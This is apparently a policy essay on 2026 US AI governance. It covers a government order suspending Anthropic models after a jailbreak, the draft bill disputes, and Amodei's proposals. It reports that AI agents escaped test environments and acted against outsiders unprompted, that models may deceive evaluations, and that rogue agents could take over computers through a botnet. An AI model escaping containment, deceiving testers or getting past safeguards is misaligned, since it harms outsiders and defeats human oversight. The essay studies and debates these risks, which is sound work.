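After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need from any AI model.

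These results make the jailbreak look minor. Sceptics had made a similar argument in April, that cheaper models can find the same flaws. Anthropic can use this argument without contradicting itself, because Amazon had apparently not obtained one of the difficult exploits that set Mythos-class models apart.

An easy exploit that gets through can be a warning that harder ones might too. The government had about a day to decide whether the gap went further than Amazon had shown, while Anthropic spent two weeks on its comparison. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the gap or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. That account would explain a temporary pause better than an order based on users' nationality, since an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one.

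### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic engineers had arrived in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think current methods cannot provide. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that the two sides had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

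Anthropic described what it had done and promised, though not which of these things the government had demanded:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests.
- It promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
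- It promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing capacity for joint research.
- It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The proposed scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same things and the gap was narrow. The company has an interest in a scale that gives such results, but an agreed scale would still have helped in June, when the two sides had no common way of describing what Amazon had found.

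Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the centre did judge the old safeguards that strong, the case for withdrawing the model looks even weaker.

### Two lessons about government power

The order divided people who had been arguing about Amodei's essay two days earlier. Some saw it as proof that the government needs the power to stop a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compared AI companies to players who want to be their own referee, and argued that government should have this authority even if its present abilities are limited. The events partly support this view, because Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, and persuasion would not have been enough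 if the jailbreak had been dangerous.

Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted neither side to have full control. She told Axios that the country needs an agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies test their models. She also suggested relying less on checks before release, which companies under pressure to launch would rush, and instead assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months. Officials had a single night after the launch to study Fable 5's underlying model, and her proposal would have given them time to do so beforehand.

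Others saw the order as proof that officials would use such a power arbitrarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that Anthropic had invited government control, but called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", Just Security reports. LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Dean Ball called the order "baffling", because the administration had been loosening limits on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off America's allies from Anthropic's models.

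The legal basis was doubtful too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", since Congress hadn't written the export rules for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Courts had also treated published computer code as protected speech. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

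Nobody has shown that the order had a political motive, though the administration's long feud with Anthropic makes it natural to suspect one. Amazon and the other companies had raised a security concern, and the government restored the models within three weeks. The process was still arbitrary, because officials had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, gave Anthropic almost no time to respond and didn't explain their concern in the letter.

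The two lessons conflict somewhat, but both fit Amodei's proposal, which asked for the power to stop releases and for limits on that power. The June order changed the case for a law because it showed that the government could already stop a release in practice. A law like his would therefore mainly set conditions for using the power rather than create it. That could appeal to people who distrust the government more than they distrust AI companies, but officials who can already act without those conditions have less reason to accept them.

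### A licensing system in practice

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were below the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the order called this "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would no longer defy the White House. The executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

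After the controls ended, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* on 2 July that the United States was still running what was essentially a licensing system while officially denying it, and that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went along. By then the government was reportedly discussing voluntary cybersecurity standards with the leading companies. A developer that met the standards could reasonably expect officials not to object to a release.

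Customers abroad had meanwhile learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Kahn reports that by August, partly because of the June order, the British government was studying how much losing access to the best American models would harm its economy and security. More companies, including American ones, were considering open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely. The most capable of these were Chinese, and users can easily remove their safeguards. If the order pushed customers towards such models, it weakened the kind of control that both the administration and Amodei wanted.

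## What has happened since July 2026

### How far the ability has spread

In April Anthropic warned that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 came close to matching it within weeks, and by 9 June Anthropic was selling a comparable closed model, Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked. Open-weight models matter more for Amodei's argument, because no developer or government can withdraw one after release. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

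The most likely match is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October. Moonshot let anyone download it from 4 November, almost exactly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In early December, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on a general index of ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

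Most of the hacking skill in Moonshot's model apparently came from elsewhere. This is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' view that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general progress in programming and reasoning. Developers may be unable to make a model very good at programming without also making it fairly good at hacking. Because the weights of Moonshot's model are public, other people can also train it further and put back some of what Moonshot left out.

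The three scores can be compared with one another, but they are little help in comparing K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview. The 81% would be comparable to Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym or its 73% on the UK institute's expert tasks only if the tasks, the number of attempts and the scaffold were the same. A single percentage also doesn't separate reaching a flaw from writing a working exploit for it. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached more flaws than it could exploit, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

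### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that helps organisations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to paid ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

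Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though that does not mean AI caused them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

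The FBI's warning comes closest to the disruption to finance, infrastructure and national security that Amodei warned of in June. But "targeting" can mean anything from scanning a company's website to cutting off power, so the warning alone doesn't show that anyone lost electricity, water or access to a bank account.

We also can't simply blame Mythos-class models for the rise. Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3.1 Pro until November, so attackers couldn't have used its public weights in the September and October breaches. They might have bought resold access to a model like Fable 5, but they would still have had to get past its safeguards. Since the attacks weren't novel, weaker models would probably have been enough for most of them.

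In the same months, companies and researchers also disclosed far more flaws than before, and attackers can study every patch. A breach count can also rise because more organisations check their systems, or because a break-in at one supplier exposes many of its customers. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using almost none of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found, which suggests that attackers were not mainly using those flaws.

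Amodei was therefore right that AI would soon make attacks a bigger problem. But on the evidence so far, attackers seem to have automated old methods against organisations with old weaknesses, which is a more ordinary route than the one Mythos Preview suggested. For that problem, the British centre's advice is more useful than a test before release, which would do nothing about a cheap open model already in circulation. Developers could, however, limit resold access by watching more closely who uses their paid models.

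### Autonomy before biology

In June, Amodei expected biological risks to follow the cyber risks, with AI acting on its own perhaps not far behind. Instead, AI acted on its own first. During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and, less severely, at Anthropic left their test environments and acted against outsiders without being instructed to. According to the chronology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), the breakouts at OpenAI began in May and the actions against outsiders in July.

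They want the world to stop building such systems, so they have a reason to stress the episode, but Amodei takes it just as seriously. If their dates are right, agents were already breaking out when he described the risk as a possibility on 10 June, and the public didn't know. This supports his view that lawmakers who wait for public evidence will act late.

It fits his June remedy less well, because the danger came from models that companies were still testing, and a check before release would have come too late. Alex Amadori had raised that objection to the June essay, and Amodei's later proposals partly address it.

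The evidence on biology has changed much less. In the virus test from Anthropic's June launch post, Mythos-class models showed a scientific ability that could help someone design a more dangerous virus, but only for one step, which was done entirely on a computer. In September, Amodei still listed bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but neither of the two developments he says changed his mind concerns biology.

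### What Amodei argued in September

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went well beyond testing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly, he writes, because AI is doing more of the work of building the next generation. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and he thinks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the episode at OpenAI, which he believes every frontier company should treat as if it had happened to them.

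Amodei now leads with AI that builds AI and AI that disobeys, rather than with Mythos Preview, which had been his "most emblematic example" of danger three months earlier. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mythos Preview still matters to this argument because the agents would need the kind of skill it showed to break into so many computers. In June he worried that a criminal would direct such a model, and by September he also worried that one might act without human direction.

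The forecast can't fail before March 2027, and because it is about what agents could do, a year in which they don't do it wouldn't clearly refute it. It also assumes that agents will become more capable without behaving better. That is possible, but companies have a strong reason to fix the behaviour now that they have seen it.

Amodei's case for slowing down resembles his case for binding rules. In June he argued that strict laws would have been premature in 2023 because nobody knew what to test for. In September he made the same point about the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, so using them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the problems that researchers need to solve, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce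 the risk.

He proposes three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
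3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of everyone else. In the essay's second part, Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

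### Karpf's criticism

Dave Karpf (2026) replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, and he thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei puts business first whenever it conflicts with those beliefs. Amodei was worried enough to ask an entire industry to slow down, yet he did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also says the proposals tend to require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already has.

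Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors, and that banks take them seriously because they fear large fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

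Money makes the problem worse. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the Anthropic employees they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, he suspects the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

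Amodei asked for compulsory testing in June, and in September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators, so Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But until a government requires them, Karpf's description of the evaluators is accurate. They can tell the public what they see if their agreement with the company allows it, but they can't make the company stop.

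Karpf also prefers tools that already exist. He cites a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That would avoid letting the companies design their own regulator. However, liability usually comes after the damage, and Amodei worries mainly about damage too large for any company to pay for.

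### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Critics found it much weaker than they had expected from Amodei's essays.

The main dispute concerned the power to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block the release or use of a model under Anthropic's draft only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of it causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft would also override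 some state AI laws.

Karpf had asked who would pay the evaluators. The draft would let the AI companies pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Ordinary companies pay their auditors on similar terms, and Arthur Andersen was working on such terms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, because the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export controls, and officials didn't have to show that anyone was in imminent danger. Whether the draft would have restricted such an order depends on whether its limits applied to other laws as well.

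The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the size of the harm. The figures of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in California's law, and a serious attack on a hospital network or a power grid could exceed them. But it is hard to show that a general-purpose model is about to cause such an attack. The power would almost certainly not have applied to Mythos Preview, since only selected defenders had access to it. It probably would not have applied to Fable 5 either, because, according to Anthropic, the jailbreak that Amazon found in June had revealed only minor flaws.

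The backlash to Anthropic's leaked AI bill came mostly from people who wanted stricter rules, the group that had been most sympathetic to the company. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some were "viscerally angry". By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the bill, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

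Anthropic's statements about the draft don't fit together well. In October a spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine, told Politico that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called those policies sensible. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, gave a similar account. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know how the framework would look as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. For instance, he wrote that ideas from the September essay were too new.

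On 7 December Amodei distanced himself further from the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he agreed that some congressional offices had asked for it, but said that he hadn't read it, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the company had made mistakes. He also described it as less than a formal bill.

The framework only partly supports what the spokesperson said. In June Anthropic had offered lawmakers a range of options, including some strict limits on the agency, so a weak version was always possible. But under the approach the framework describes, an agency could also act over missing reports or an inadequate evaluation. Those grounds are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe, and they give a company a reason to cooperate before anything goes wrong. According to Politico, the draft would not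 have let the government block a model on those grounds.

The episode shows that "binding rules" can mean very different things once someone writes them down. It doesn't show that Amodei's public argument was insincere, and a chief executive may well not read every draft his staff produce. Mowshowitz argues that Congress tends to treat a company's draft as an opening offer, so a weak text from the company best known for safety makes a strong law less likely. Cimino's answer, that the draft was a translation and not a wish list, doesn't remove that effect.

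### What Amodei asked for in November

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November. He opens by arguing that the danger of AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how well societies govern it. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. This argument doesn't rely on Mythos Preview either.

He outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of frontier AI development. His position on risk assessments has moved a long way since June. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before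 using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Mostly release, with some duties for internal models | Release or use | Training and internal use as well |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of great harm | Failure to meet the safety standard for its level of ability |
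| AI that improves AI | One of four risks to test for | Not a separate ground for blocking | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days |

The November essay also takes a different position on state laws from the October draft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei now writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei adds that a company shouldn't escape liability for harm merely because it complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position partly meets Karpf's wish for more liability, though Amodei wants regulation as well.

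Anthropic has started applying some of this to itself. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better from theft and improve their behaviour. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its classifiers against misuse improve, which is more cautious than the approach it took when it launched Fable 5 in June.

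Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future ones, a much shorter delay than the one it wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the period could grow. The difference makes some sense because, as Amodei points out, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would lose much of its position if it waited a long time and nobody else did. But two weeks is very little time to discover that a model behaves badly in subtle ways.

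Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public by then, rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise makes it harder to describe the delay as a great sacrifice. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September after a security incident.

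Some of Amodei's allies on safety think he is still asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that a slowdown in one country can make the risks very small. He believes researchers need many years to learn how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then be the first to build AI far more intelligent than people.

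Geoffrey Douglas, in the conservative Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), objects that the government could stop a company from building a more powerful model without showing that the model was dangerous. It would only have to show that the company hadn't met a standard for that level of ability. Douglas asks how an agency would set such a standard. He quotes Amodei's admission in September that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests, and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them.

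This objection also applies to the June comparison with aircraft, since an aeroplane doesn't perform better because an inspector is on board. If models can recognise a test and deceive the testers, a pass means less, and the most capable models will be the hardest to certify. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer, because they would see how a company trains a model as well as how the finished model performs. Douglas concludes that the government can't know better than the builders, but that is a poor reason to leave the decision to the builders if they can't tell either.

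### The law at the start of December

Mythos Preview influenced at least one member of Congress before Amodei published his essay. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, wrote that the announcement of the model's hacking abilities led her to support a federal AI bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state AI laws. They released a 269-page discussion draft in early June, about a week before Amodei's essay.

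On 23 July the two introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the discussion draft became a bill in only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress and a small exception to Amodei's complaint that it is slow. The bill has yet to pass. At the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain, and Lotz wrote that the states had led AI regulation so far.

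The United States has no federal law of the kind Amodei called for in June. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The executive order of 2 June made early government access to new models voluntary. The order of 12 June showed that officials will use export controls to stop a release, but Congress hasn't set a standard for when they should.

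The European Union has the closest thing to what Amodei proposed. Since 2 August, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). An American company can still release a model in the United States even if the Commission has barred it from the European market.
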